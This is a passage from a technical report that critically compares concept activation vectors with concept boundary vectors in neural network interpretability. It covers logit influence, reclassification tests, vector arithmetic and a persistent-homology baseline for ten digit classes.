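A direction doesn't show how widely a concept's activations spread or whether they form separate groups. The CBV's agreement score R doesn't show this either, because it contains no information about activations away from the boundary.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region of activation space, called a concept activation region. They find it with a support vector machine that uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity between two activations. An activation belongs to the region if its weighted similarity to the concept's examples sufficiently exceeds its weighted similarity to the other examples. The region can curve or have several parts, so it could contain both the zebras and the tigers in their example, which places four animals at the corners of a square.

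Crabbé and van der Schaar report that concept activation regions capture the distribution of concepts better than CAVs do, and that explanations based on them agree more closely with human annotations. But a curved region has no single normal, so one can't compare two concepts with a single cosine similarity.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, keep a central direction but add measures of spread. Their "capsule" has three parts:

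- The axis is the average of the concept's activations, each first scaled to unit length, and then rescaled to unit length itself. This is the CBV's formula applied to activations instead of differences between them.
- The span is the largest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the axis and any of the activations.
- The norm bounds are the lengths of the shortest and longest activations.

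For the three striped photographs in the toy example, the axis is (0.83, 0.55), the span is 0.034 and the lengths range from 5 to 7.07.

Tang and colleagues look for sub-groups by plotting the share of activations within each cosine distance of the axis. A flat stretch between two steep rises suggests separate clusters. But the plot can miss clusters that are equally far from the axis. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of zebras at (4, 0) and tigers at (0, 4), every striped photograph has a cosine distance of 0.29 from the axis, so the curve has a single jump even though there are two groups.

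Tang and colleagues fitted capsules to 50 examples of each concept and found that, on average, 94.3% of 50 new examples fell inside. This is weak evidence for the capsule shape, because almost any set of points would give a similar result. A new example has a 2 in 51 chance of being shorter or longer than all 50 fitted ones, and about a 1 in 51 chance of being further from the axis than all of them. So about 94% of new examples should fall inside, even if all 100 images are unrelated.

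The other measure is more informative. It is the share of images inside the capsule that show the concept, when equal numbers of images with and without the concept are tested. A share of 0.50 means no separation. For 1,000 visual concepts in the image encoder CLIP and two vision-language models, the average was between 0.50 and 0.55, so the capsules contained almost as many images without the concept as with it.

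## Which vector changes the classifier's output more?

In most of Walker's tests, CBVs changed the digit network's output more than CAVs did. He reports the results mainly as plots and general statements, so the numbers below were calculated for this report unless credited to him.

The digit network has two convolutional layers, a max-pooling layer (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch), a linear embedding layer with 64 outputs and a linear output layer that computes the ten logits. ReLUs separate the layers. Walker trained the network on MNIST for 5 epochs with the Adam optimiser, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001. He treated each digit as a concept and recorded the 64 activations after the embedding layer for every image the network classified correctly. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, he trained a CAV for 100 epochs and fitted a CBV in 10,000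 steps.

### Logit influence

Walker's main measure is logit influence, the average rate at which a class's logit changes when activations move along a concept vector. For a vector v and a class k,

LI_k(v) = average of ∇h_k(a) · v over the target concept's activations a.

Logit influence is the average of the conceptual sensitivities that Kim and colleagues defined. It therefore reflects their magnitudes, whereas the TCAV score counts only how many are positive. A good vector for 0_6 should raise the logit for 0 and lower the logit for 6.

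Walker first checked that every vector influenced its target class more than any other class. *Concept Boundary Vectors* reports that the CBV raised the target's logit more than the CAV did in almost all cases, and that CBVs also lowered the source's logit more. Walker concludes that the CBV represents the relationship between two concepts better than the CAV does.

The average covers only the target class's activations, even when the logit is the source class's. For 0_6, it measures the effect of moving images of 0 further away from 6 and leaves out the effect of moving images of 6 towards 0. Whether this matters depends on exactly where Walker recorded the activations.

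### What the output weights already tell us

If the activations were recorded after the ReLU, directly before the output layer, the logit influence is w_k · v for every image, where w_k holds the output layer's weights for class k. Averaging over images therefore makes no difference, as with conceptual sensitivity at that layer.

The network predicts the target rather than the source when the target's logit is higher, so the relevant quantity is how fast the target's lead grows:

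(w_target − w_source) · v.

Adding a unit vector v to the activations raises the target class's logit relative to the source class's most when v points along w_target − w_source, the normal to the network's own class boundary. Other researchers routinely use this direction. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII* computes it for a small network with 200 hidden neurons and two labels by subtracting one label's output weights from the other's.

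The toy network from earlier, with logits 2·z1 + z2 − 3 for "zebra" and z1 + z2 for "horse", shows how the three vectors compare:

| Vector | Influence on "zebra" | Influence on "horse" | Growth of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV (0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| CBV (0.85, 0.53) | 2.23 | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| Weight difference (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The CBV does better than the CAV in every column. This matches the pattern Walker reports, except that here all three vectors raise the source's logit. The weight difference raises the "zebra" logit less than the CBV does, but it increases the lead fastest. The vector that raises the target's logit most is therefore not necessarily the best one for changing the prediction.

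Walker didn't include the weight difference in his comparison. With it, he could have expressed each vector's effect on the lead as a share of the maximum. In the toy network, this share is 60% for the CAV and 85% for the CBV. For unit vectors, the share is the cosine similarity with the weight difference. If a CBV raises the target's logit more and lowers the source's logit more than a CAV of the same length, it must be closer to the class boundary's normal, but the plots don't show how close either vector is.

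The difference of means would be another useful comparison, because under neural collapse it points in the same direction as the weight difference. It might have matched or beaten the CBV even in a partly collapsed network.

A researcher who only wants to change a prediction between two of the network's classes could use the difference between their output-layer weights, without any example images. Concept vectors are needed in earlier layers and for concepts such as "striped" that have no logit. The digit network is a useful test case because the answer is known, but a high score there doesn't guarantee a good vector for "striped".

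### The source results may not be separate evidence

Walker presents the stronger suppression of the source as further evidence for CBVs. But if the output layer comes directly after the recorded activations, the source results largely repeat the target results.

The vector 0_6, written v, changes the logit for 0 at the rate w_0 · v. Swapping target and source reverses v, so 6_0 changes the same logit at the rate −w_0 · v. The first rate belongs to the results for targets and the second to the results for sources. If the CBV for 0_6 raises the logit for 0 more than the CAV does, the CBV for 6_0 must lower it more than the CAV for 6_0 does. The reversal is exact for CBVs under the intended algorithm, and for CAVs apart from randomness in training.

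The argument fails if Walker recorded the activations before the ReLU, which his description leaves open. A neuron with a negative activation then has no effect on the logits, and a small step doesn't change that. Logit influence becomes

Σ_j p_j · w_kj · v_j,

where p_j is the share of the target's activations in which neuron j is positive. Suppose a neuron is active for every 6 and for no 0, and a high value raises the logit for 6. A vector for 0_6 should lower this neuron's activation. For images of 6 that would help, but p_j is zero for images of 0, so the neuron adds nothing to the measured influence. Averaging over the source's activations instead would include it.

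### Did the vectors have the same length?

Doubling a vector's length doubles its logit influence, so two vectors can differ in influence just because they differ in length. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by defining conceptual sensitivity for a unit CAV. Walker's definition of logit influence doesn't require unit vectors, and his description of the experiment doesn't mention rescaling the vectors.

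If the CAV were the classifier's raw weight vector, its length would depend on the scale of the activations and on how long training lasted. A classifier whose weight vector has length 1 gives a probability of 99.3% to an activation 5 units from its hyperplane. Training could therefore leave a CAV quite short in a layer where the digits lie far apart, but the CAV would have to grow much longer in a layer where they lie close together.

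The CBV could also have the wrong length. If its length isn't fixed, training pushes its dot products with the boundary normal vectors towards 1. For these to average exactly 1, the CBV must be at least 1/R long, where R is the length of the average boundary normal vector. If R is 0.5, the CBV would be at least 2 units long, which would at least double its measured influence compared with a unit-length vector. The increase would be larger for a pair of digits with a less uniform boundary.

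Walker's plots understate the advantage of CBVs if the CAVs were longer than the CBVs, and overstate it if the CAVs were shorter. Dividing each vector by its length before computing the influence would remove this uncertainty.

### Turning a 0 into a 2

Walker's reclassification test doesn't have this problem. He moves an activation from an image of 0 along the vector for 2_0 until the network classifies it as a 2, and measures how far it had to move. That distance depends only on the vector's direction.

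He first used only the images of 0 whose activations are in the boundary pairs, because these need the smallest change. He found the required movement in activation space, then searched for noise that would produce it when added to the image. The altered images still looked largely like the originals, and those made with the CBV were closer to the originals than those made with the CAV.

The CBV is computed from these same boundary pairs, so it might have overfitted to them. To check, Walker repeated the activation part of the test on the whole cloud of 0s, and the CBV kept its advantage. He takes this as evidence against overfitting, and adds that the CBV could generalise this way only if assumption A2 (homogeneity) holds.

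However, a linear output layer would produce the same generalisation without A2. If the source leads by L at some activation, the distance along a unit vector v to the tie between the two classes is

L / [(w_target − w_source) · v].

Only the lead L varies between images; the denominator is constant. In the toy network, the plain photographs at (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3) must move 1.67, 3.33 and 5 units along the CAV before "zebra" scores as high as "horse", or 1.18, 2.35 and 3.53 units along the CBV. The CAV distance is 1.42 times the CBV distance for all three photographs, so a comparison of the two vectors on the photograph nearest the boundary also holds for the other two.

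The ratio can vary if a third digit has the highest logit at the tie, or if Walker recorded the activations before the ReLU. In the second case, the result for the whole cloud would be more informative. Otherwise, that result mostly confirms that the CBV is better aligned with the boundary between 0 and 2.

The image part of the test is informative because the formula doesn't guarantee its result. A short movement in activation space can still require a large change in the pixels. But Walker illustrates the test with a single pair of digits, so it's unclear how often the CBV would need the smaller change.

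### Erasing the middle of an 8

To find which parts of an image affect its activation along a vector, Walker took images of 8 from the boundary pairs and, for each one, looked for the pixel change of length 1 that would move its activation furthest along the vector for 0_8. For small changes, this means following the gradient of v · g(x) with respect to the pixels, where v is the vector and g(x) is the activation.

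Both the CAV and the CBV responded negatively to pixels in the centre of the image. This makes sense because removing the strokes that cross in the middle of an 8 leaves something like a 0. Both vectors therefore capture a real visual difference between the digits, but that gives no reason to prefer either. The weight difference would probably produce a similar picture, since a network that distinguishes 8s from 0s is likely to use the centre too.

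### Adding concept vectors

If 0_6 points from 6 to 0 and 6_8 points from 8 to 6, their sum should point from 8 to 0. Walker tested this by adding the two vectors and comparing the sum with eight candidates, the vectors that point to 0 from each digit other than 0 and 6. The test succeeded if 0_8 had the highest dot product with the sum. With 90 starting pairs and eight choices for the third digit, there are 720 tests for each kind of vector, and picking a candidate at random would succeed in 12.5% of them.

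According to *Concept Boundary Vectors*, most tests succeeded, and CBVs succeeded much more often than CAVs. In the successful tests, the sum was also more similar to the correct vector when both were CBVs.

For some vectors, the sum points in exactly the right direction whatever the network has learned. If every vector is a difference between two class averages, then

(m_0 − m_6) + (m_6 − m_8) = m_0 − m_8.

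The average for 6 cancels, so the sum has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the correct vector. The output weights cancel in the same way: (w_0 − w_6) + (w_6 − w_8) = w_0 − w_8. So do the differences between any ten points, even ten chosen at random. If the test compared cosine similarities, all these vectors would pass it, unless another candidate happened to point in the same direction as the correct one.

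Rescaling the differences to unit length breaks the exact equality unless the averages are all equally far apart, as they are under neural collapse. Then 0_6 has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with all eight candidates, so it doesn't help to choose between them. The vector 6_8 has a similarity of 0.5 with 0_8, because both point away from 8, and 0 with the other seven. The sum therefore has a similarity of 1 with 0_8 and 0.5 with the rest. Vectors with the same source only need to be somewhat similar for the sum to pick the right candidate.

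The CBV is an average of differences between individual activations, so it should do well, but it isn't guaranteed to pass. The 6s paired with the 0s may not be the same 6s that are paired with the 8s, in which case their activations don't cancel.

The reason CAVs did worse is less obvious. A classifier can tilt away from the difference of means to cancel noise and still pass the test. If each CAV is Σ⁻¹ times a difference of means, with the same matrix Σ for all pairs, the middle digit cancels as before. CAVs may therefore have done worse because the tilt differs between pairs or because training adds randomness.

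Random starting weights alone could have a large effect. If the classes are equally far apart, but each CAV keeps a residue of its starting weights as long as the part it has learned, the similarity between the sum and the correct vector falls from 1 to about 0.41. Chance overlaps between residues would then sometimes make another candidate more similar to the sum. Because the arrangement of the classes hasn't changed, such failures would come from how the analyst trained the classifiers, not from how the network represents digits.

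Walker's criterion is a dot product, so a candidate much longer than the others can score highest despite having a worse direction. The longer of the two added vectors also contributes more to their sum. Even differences between class averages can fail because of these length effects if the candidates keep their original lengths.

In his summary, *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker connects this result to a well-known observation about word embeddings, which represent words as points. Adding the step from "king" to "queen" to the point for "man" leads somewhere near "woman". That is a stronger property than the one he tested on digits, because it requires two separate pairs to differ by the same step, so that the four points form a parallelogram. The digit test chains two steps through a shared digit, which only requires a triangle, and any three points form one. An equivalent test for images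 would need pairs that differ in the same way, such as a horse with and without stripes and a cow with and without stripes.

### A vision transformer

Walker also computed both kinds of vector at each layer of a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, using the dataset's ten categories as concepts. He took the activations from the class token, a position in the network that gathers information about the whole image.

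CBVs in the later layers depend on fewer boundary pairs, so Walker ran further tests for overfitting. One used Nicolson and colleagues' consistency error, which compares the effect of moving along a concept's vector in one layer with the effect of moving along its vector in a later layer. Between layers 10 and 11, CBVs typically had a lower error than CAVs. Walker rescaled each vector to the average length of the target's activations, so differences in vector length don't affect this comparison. But a step that long is as large as a typical activation, so a low error is only weak evidence about the effect of small changes.

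The published formula may also contain a misprint, because it uses the earlier layer's vector twice and never uses the later layer's. All the layers have the same number of dimensions, so a program with this error would still run, but it would measure something else. Walker probably used the correct vectors, but confirming this would require checking the code.

Walker tracked the consistency error through the network for four pairs of categories, such as aeroplane and bird. The error peaked around layers 5 and 6 and was lowest in the last layers. In most cases, this pattern was clearest for CBVs. Classifiers trained on the activations could already distinguish the categories fairly accurately by layer 6, so he suggests that the middle layers separate finer details, which the later layers then refine. This is possible, but the error is an absolute distance that grows with the length of the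 activations, so some of the rise and fall could come from changes in that length between layers.

The other test compared concept vectors with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns, without concept labels, to reconstruct activations from a small number of active features. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and an analyst can infer what it might represent from the images that activate it most strongly.

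For automobiles and horses at layer 11, the features most similar to either concept vector responded to images related to the target, while randomly chosen features did not. At both layer 6 and layer 11, the features were more similar to the CBV than to the CAV. Similarity to both kinds of vector increased through the layers.

All these similarities were fairly small, which Walker thinks may mean that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong measure. His notes on the work of Kim and colleagues describe a similar experiment on a vision transformer, in which feature 1432 resembled the CAV for "frog", possibly because it encoded the frog's colour. Whether the similarities are above chance depends on how many features he searched. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.04, but the best match among about 1,400 random features would have a cosine of about 0.12.

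According to the same notes, features at layer 11 had recognisable meaning, whereas those at layer 3 had little. The notes also report that the training loss of CAVs fell from layer to layer. The fall in CAV loss is better evidence that the categories became more separated than the fall in CBV loss is, because a CAV's loss doesn't depend on the number of boundary pairs.

### One CAV for each pair

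Walker doesn't mention training the networks more than once in these experiments, or training several CAVs for the same pair. *E-TCAV* normally computes 30 vectors for each concept and marks results that fail a significance test. The 90 pairs of digits can't replace such repetition because they all come from one network and share the same ten sets of activations.

Repeating the training matters more for CAVs than for CBVs, because the starting weights can affect a CAV's direction. Suppose CAVs trained for the same pair from different starting weights have an average pairwise cosine similarity of c, and the part that varies between runs has no effect on the logits on average. A single unit-length CAV then has, on average, √c times the influence of the direction the runs share. Averaging many CAVs and rescaling the result to unit length would therefore increase the influence by about 12% if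 c is 0.8 and about 41% if c is 0.5.

Some of the CBV's advantage could therefore come from comparing it with a single noisy CAV. Training 30 CAVs for each pair of digits would show how much, and it would take little compute because each classifier has only 64 weights. Retraining the digit network a few times would show whether CBVs also have more influence than CAVs in other networks.

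## Why might the two behave differently in topological analysis?

Walker also compared the overall shapes of the two sets of vectors. For each method, he treated the digit network's 90 vectors as points and applied persistent homology, which records the distance scales at which clusters, loops and higher-dimensional holes appear and disappear. This comparison needs a baseline because vectors between pairs of classes form many loops even when the classes have no interesting structure.

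The baseline and the predictions below are original calculations, not findings from Walker's experiments.

### Distances between directions

Rescaling a vector to unit length puts its tip on a sphere of radius 1, which for the digit network lies in a 64-dimensional space. The geodesic distance between two tips is the length of the shortest path along the sphere's surface, and it equals the angle between the two vectors. Cosine similarities of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 correspond to distances of 0, 60, 90 and 180 degrees.

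*Concept Boundary Vectors* justifies this step with evidence that concept vectors don't necessarily belong in ordinary Euclidean space. But the angle comes from the same dot product as the cosine similarity, so it adds no information about any pair of vectors. Even straight-line distances between the vectors' tips would give the same loops in the same order, because they always increase with the angle. Persistent homology is still useful here because it summarises all 4,005 angles among the 90 vectors at once.

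### How loops appear and fill in

Persistent homology builds a shape from the points and records how it changes as a distance scale increases from zero. *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) defines this shape, the Vietoris–Rips complex, as the collection of all finite groups of points whose pairwise distances are within the scale. An edge therefore joins any two points within that distance, and a triangle fills in as soon as all three of its edges are present.

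For example, four points might lie on a circle at 0, 70, 150 and 240 degrees. Neighbouring points are then 70, 80, 90 and 120 degrees apart, and opposite points are 150 and 170 degrees apart.

| Scale | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0° | There are four separate points. |
| 70° | The first and second points join, leaving three pieces. |
| 80° | The third point joins them, leaving two pieces. |
| 90° | The fourth point joins, leaving one piece, an open chain. |
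| 120° | An edge between the fourth and first points closes the chain into a loop. |
| 150° | An edge between the first and third points completes two triangles, which fill the loop. |

A feature's birth is the scale at which it appears, and its death is the scale at which it disappears. H0 is the part of persistent homology that records connected pieces. Here, four pieces are born at 0 degrees. Three of them die, at 70, 80 and 90 degrees, and the last never dies. H1 records loops, and here it contains one, which is born at 120 degrees and dies at 150 degrees.

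A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with its birth on the horizontal axis and its death on the vertical axis. Features that last longer lie further above the diagonal where birth equals death. The loop in the example lasts 30 degrees. If the four points were evenly spaced, the loop would appear at 90 degrees and last until 180. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (Purvine, Brown and colleagues) describes the list of births and deaths as a topological fingerprint of the points.

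The meaning of H0 and H1 depends on what the points represent. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) applies the method to a network's activations and uses only H0, which tracks how clusters form and merge, because this shows whether the network separates its classes. According to the paper, a loop (H1) would describe the shape of one class's activations, such as a ring.

Walker's points are vectors from one digit to another. A cluster is therefore a group of similar changes, such as several ways of turning other digits into a 0. A loop is a sequence of changes, each similar to the next, that returns to the first one.

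### A baseline for ten classes

Suppose the averages of the ten classes are all equally far from each other, like the corners of a regular simplex. The vector for each ordered pair of digits runs from one average to the other. The angle between two such vectors then depends only on which digits they have in common:

| Relation to 0_6 | Example | Angle | Number of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same target or same source | 0_8 or 3_6 | 60° | 16 |
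| No digit in common | 3_8 | 90° | 56 |
| One vector's target is the other's source | 6_8 or 3_0 | 120° | 16 |
| Reversed | 6_0 | 180° | 1 |

The 60-degree angle is the corner of the equilateral triangle that any three class averages form.

No vectors connect below 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, each vector connects to the 16 others that share its source or target, which joins all 90 vectors into a single component. H0 therefore has 89 deaths, all at 60 degrees.

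We can count the loops by arranging the vectors in a 10 by 10 grid, with one row for each target and one column for each source. The diagonal is empty because there is no vector from a digit to itself. *Root polytopes and growth series of root lattices* (Ardila, Beck and colleagues, 2008) uses the same kind of grid to study these vectors in pure mathematics. At 60 degrees, two cells are joined if they share a row or column.

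The nine vectors in a row are all joined to each other, so every triangle among them is filled and the row contains no holes. Shrinking the row to a single node therefore doesn't create or destroy any loops. The same is true of each column. Each vector belongs to exactly one row and one column, so it becomes an edge between that row's node and that column's node. The result is a graph with 20 nodes and 90 edges.

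Connecting 20 nodes without any loops takes 19 edges. Each further edge closes one new independent loop, so the number of loops is

90 − 20 + 1 = 71.

"Independent" means no loop in the count is a combination of the others. For instance, if two holes lie side by side, the path around both doesn't count as a third loop.

Fewer classes give fewer loops:

| Classes | Vectors | Nodes | Loops at 60° | Angle at which they fill |
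|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 120° |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 90° |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 11 | 90° |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 71 | 90° |

With three classes, the six vectors are the corners of a regular hexagon. With four, as Ardila and colleagues show, the vectors are the midpoints of a cube's edges. Joining these midpoints produces a solid with eight triangular faces and six square ones. At 60 degrees, the triangles are filled and the squares are open, so the surface is like a hollow ball with six holes. It has five independent loops, because the path around the sixth hole is a combination of the paths around the other five.

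### Why every loop fills at 90 degrees

The shortest loop that isn't already filled has four vectors, with two targets and two sources. An example goes from 0_6 to 0_8, 3_8, 3_6 and back to 0_6. Consecutive vectors share a digit and are 60 degrees apart. Opposite corners, such as 0_6 and 3_8, share no digit and are 90 degrees apart. When the scale reaches 90 degrees, the diagonals appear and the loop fills.

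Longer loops break up into such squares. The hexagon formed by the six vectors among 0, 1 and 2 has no 90-degree diagonals, but if there is a fourth digit, adding 3_0, 3_1 and 3_2 covers the hexagon with three squares and four triangles. With only three classes, these extra vectors don't exist, so the loop lasts until 120 degrees.

A result from geometry shows that no loop is an exception. The root polytope is the solid whose corners are the difference vectors. For ten classes, it has nine dimensions and 90 corners. According to Ardila and colleagues, its edges join exactly the pairs of vectors that share a target or a source, which gives 8 · 9 · 10 = 720 edges. *Classification of uniform flag triangulations of the boundary of the full root* (2019) describes each face as a product of two simplices. Every two-dimensional face is therefore either a triangle, which is the product of a triangle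 and a point, or a square, which is the product of two line segments.

Any closed path along the edges of a convex solid is a combination of the outlines of its two-dimensional faces. The triangles fill at 60 degrees and the squares at 90, so all 71 loops are born at 60 degrees and die at 90, a lifetime of 30 degrees. On a persistence diagram they would look like a single dot.

The persistent loops in this baseline come entirely from taking differences between every pair of ten points. *Concept Boundary Vectors* explains loops similarly but attributes them to the network's concepts. In its account, vectors with the same target tend to be similar and form chains, which connect when some vectors with different targets are also similar. The baseline has both kinds of similarity even though no digit resembles another, because the rows of the grid form the chains and the columns connect them.

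Many of the same loops would appear if the class averages were replaced with ten random points from a 64-dimensional normal distribution, though the loops would be less uniform and often shorter. Such points are nearly equally far apart, so the angles between their difference vectors would typically be within about 6 degrees of 60 when the vectors share a target or a source, and within about 7 degrees of 90 when they share no digit. Persistent loops among concept vectors are therefore not evidence that the network has organised its concepts in an interesting way. A difference between the loops of CAVs and CBVs could still be informative.

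### How much movement can the loops survive?

Real concept vectors deviate from the baseline, and Chazal and colleagues give a limit on how much such deviations can change a diagram. If no distance between two points changes by more than ε, one can match the features of the old and new diagrams so that no birth or death moves by more than ε. Only features that last at most 2ε may have no match. An earlier paper proved this for finite sets of points, and Chazal and colleagues extended it to many infinite sets.

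If every vector turns by at most d degrees, the angle between any two changes by at most 2d, because both may move. Births and deaths therefore also change by at most 2d. In the worst case, a baseline loop appears at 60 + 2d and fills at 90 − 2d. It is guaranteed to survive as long as

60 + 2d < 90 − 2d,

which means d must be below 7.5 degrees.

At d = 10, the theorem no longer guarantees that the loops survive. They could still all survive, because the worst case requires the sides of a square to lengthen while its diagonals shorten. The theorem applies equally to CAVs and CBVs, so a difference can only come from how far each kind of vector moves and in what pattern.

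### Noise from training the classifiers

Training may add more noise to CAVs than to CBVs, which is one reason to expect a difference. Walker computed both kinds of vector from the same images, so the choice of images affects both. Wenkmann and Garreau name randomness in training the classifier as the other source of variation in CAVs. That randomness doesn't affect CBVs, although Walker's step-by-step fitting may add some noise to them.

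Suppose training tilts each CAV away from its baseline direction by an angle φ, in a direction perpendicular to all the baseline vectors and to every other tilt. The cosine similarity between two CAVs is then cos²φ times the cosine similarity of their baseline directions. Two CAVs trained for the same pair would have a similarity of c = cos²φ. Vectors that were 60 degrees apart move to arccos(c/2) apart, while perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular.

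| Tilt of each CAV | Similarity between two runs | Loops appear | Loops fill | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 60.0° | 90° | 30.0° |
| 10° | 0.97 | 61.0° | 90° | 29.0° |
| 20° | 0.88 | 63.8° | 90° | 26.2° |
| 30° | 0.75 | 68.0° | 90° | 22.0° |
| 45° | 0.50 | 75.5° | 90° | 14.5° |
| 60° | 0.25 | 82.8° | 90° | 7.2° |

All 71 loops survive in this idealised case, even at tilts far above 7.5 degrees, but they become shorter-lived. In a space with only 64 dimensions, random tilts would overlap by chance, which would scatter the angles by about 4 to 6 degrees at a tilt of 45 degrees. This scatter would usually shorten the loops' lifetimes further, because a loop appears only when its last edge does and can start to fill as soon as its first diagonal appears. The scatter could also create new, brief loops.

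Noise should make H0 deaths later and less uniform. The delay would be smaller than the table suggests, because a piece merges through its nearest neighbour, not a typical one. At a tilt of 45 degrees, each vector has 16 neighbours at around 75.5 degrees, and the nearest would typically be about 65 to 69 degrees away. Even among 90 completely random directions, nearest neighbours would be only a little over 70 degrees away. The effect of noise should therefore be clearer in H1 than in H0, as a loss of long-lasting loops.

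The amount of noise in Walker's CAVs is unknown. The highest average similarity that Schmalwasser and colleagues found between repeated support vector machine CAVs was 0.45. At that similarity, the baseline loops would last about 13 degrees. Walker's CAVs are probably less noisy, because he used far more images, kept them fixed and worked with a much smaller layer.

Walker's existing vectors could provide an estimate of c without new training. The CAVs for 0_6 and 6_0 should be exact opposites, so if their noise is independent, the similarity between 0_6 and the reverse of 6_0 is c. The 45 pairs of digits give 45 estimates. The 7.5-degree guarantee corresponds to c = 0.983, so the two CAVs would be at least 169 degrees apart.

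This prediction assumes that each classifier starts from different random weights. If a program resets the random seed before every run, all 90 CAVs start from the same weights. The CAVs then share any part of these weights that training leaves unchanged, which makes them more similar instead of less. If this shared part is as long as the part that training adds, the baseline loops appear at 41 degrees and fill at 60. They therefore last about 19 degrees, which is shorter than in the baseline, but H0's deaths come earlier instead of later. Comparing H0 could therefore show which kind of noise is present.

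Training the network itself also introduces random variation, which affects the activations from which both kinds of vector come. Purvine and colleagues trained 100 copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. They built persistence diagrams from the activations at each layer and measured the distances between the diagrams. The pattern of distances hardly depended on the seed. A layer's distances to the other layers of its own network had an average correlation of about 0.91 with its distances to the layers of another network. This suggests that persistent homology can give reproducible results for activations, but the experiment included no concept vectors and no classifiers trained on the activations.

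### When each pair has its own tilt

CAVs can also move away from the baseline because a classifier tilts to cancel noise within the two classes, as in the example with shared brightness. Retraining wouldn't remove this tilt. In the simplest model, the CAV for 0_6 is Σ⁻¹(m_0 − m_6), where Σ is again the covariance matrix.

If Σ is the same for every pair of digits, the CAVs are still differences between ten points, namely the class averages after multiplication by Σ⁻¹. These ten points may be unevenly spaced, which changes the angles, but the vectors before rescaling still satisfy an identity that Ardila and colleagues use for the root polytope:

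0_6 + 3_8 = 0_8 + 3_6.

Both sides equal m_0 + m_3 − m_6 − m_8, so the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram. But if the spread differs between digits, each pair can have its own Σ. The terms then no longer cancel, and the four corners need not lie in a plane.

Bending a square out of its plane while keeping its sides the same length makes its loop fill sooner, because at least one diagonal gets shorter. For any four points, the sum of the squared diagonals equals the sum of the squared sides minus 4x², where x is the distance between the midpoints of the diagonals. In a flat parallelogram, the midpoints coincide and x is zero. If bending separates the midpoints without changing the side lengths, the sum of the squared diagonals falls, so at least one diagonal must shorten.

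The size of this effect depends on the directions of the tilts. In the earlier two-feature example, the classifier tilted by 34 degrees. If each CAV in a square tilts by the same angle into its own perpendicular direction, the sides grow from 60 to 70 degrees while the diagonals stay at 90, so the loop lasts 20 degrees instead of 30.

Tilts from the covariance should therefore affect H0 and H1 much as noise does, producing more varied merges and shorter loops. Training 30 CAVs for each pair and averaging them could separate the two explanations, because averaging would restore loops that noise had shortened but would not change tilts caused by the covariance.

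CBVs can break the identity too, but their better results in Walker's addition tests suggest they may be closer to additive than CAVs. Longer-lasting loops among CBVs would fit that result, but they wouldn't be independent evidence that CBVs represent concepts better, because vectors close to the differences between ten evenly spaced points tend to pass the addition test and also form long-lasting loops.

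### Uneven gaps between classes

CBVs could also differ more from each other because they follow the local gaps between the clouds. The 0s closest to the 6s may be quite different from the 0s closest to the 7s, so the local gaps can be less regular than the distances between class averages.

Such variety can shorten the lifetimes of loops as well as lengthen them, so it doesn't necessarily make the topological features more distinct. Suppose that 7 and 9 are half as far apart as every other pair of digits. To keep the calculation simple, let each vector be the difference between two representative points, one for each digit. The vectors 0_7 and 0_9 are then only 29 degrees apart, while 0_9 and 3_9 are still 60 degrees apart. The loop through 0_7, 0_9, 3_9 and 3_7 is now a narrow rectangle instead of a square. It appears at 60 degrees and fills at 68, so it lasts only 8 degrees.

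Other arrangements have the opposite effect. If 0 and 3 are 1.2 units apart, as are 7 and 9, and every other distance among these four digits is 1 unit, the same loop appears at 74 degrees. Its diagonals fill it at 116 degrees, so it could last 42 degrees unless other vectors fill it first.

If the gaps are uneven, H0 deaths should span a wider range. Some vectors would merge well below 60 degrees, as 0_7 and 0_9 do in the first example, and others would merge later. H1 births and deaths should also vary more, but the average lifetime could be longer or shorter depending on which digits are close to each other. The claim that CBVs respond more to local geometry therefore doesn't by itself imply more persistent loops.

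### Why the difference might be small

Ideally, both sets have the same symmetry, because each consists of 45 pairs of opposite vectors. If 0_6 is 50 degrees from 0_8, it is 130 degrees from 8_0. The 90 vectors in each set therefore add up to zero, which fixes the average cosine similarity between two different vectors at −1/89, or about −0.01. The two sets can differ only in how these similarities are arranged.

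Reversing every vector leaves all the angles unchanged and swaps the rows and columns of the grid, so each loop has a mirror image with the same birth and death. This symmetry holds for both CAVs and CBVs, so it gives no reason to expect them to differ in H0 or H1.

Neural collapse gives a stronger reason to expect agreement. If the activations have collapsed to evenly spaced class averages and the CAVs have no residue or intercept problem, both methods give the same 90 vectors. Their diagrams would then be identical, with 89 deaths at 60 degrees in H0 and 71 loops from 60 to 90 degrees in H1. Partial collapse would tend to make both diagrams more like this, although it wouldn't remove noise from the CAVs' starting weights.

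The limit from Chazal and colleagues also applies directly to the two sets. If the CAV and the CBV for each pair of digits are at most δ degrees apart, one can match the features of the two diagrams so that births and deaths differ by at most 2δ. For example, if no matching keeps the differences below 20 degrees, the CAV and CBV for at least one pair must be at least 10 degrees apart. A large difference in topology therefore requires a large angle between at least one CAV and its corresponding CBV, which one could find more easily by measuring all 90 of these angles.

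Two different sets of concept vectors can have the same persistence diagram, because the diagram depends only on the angles within each set. Rotating all 90 CAVs together by 40 degrees would leave the diagram unchanged, but might completely change the vectors' effect on the network's output. Swapping the labels of 0_6 and 3_8 wouldn't change the diagram either. Athreya and Rosen keep track of which labelled images make up each cluster, because common numerical summaries of persistence discard this information. For concept vectors, the same approach would mean listing the digit pairs in each long-lasting loop and checking whether they are just two targets crossed with two sources, as in the baseline.

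## What did the topological comparison of the two sets of vectors find?

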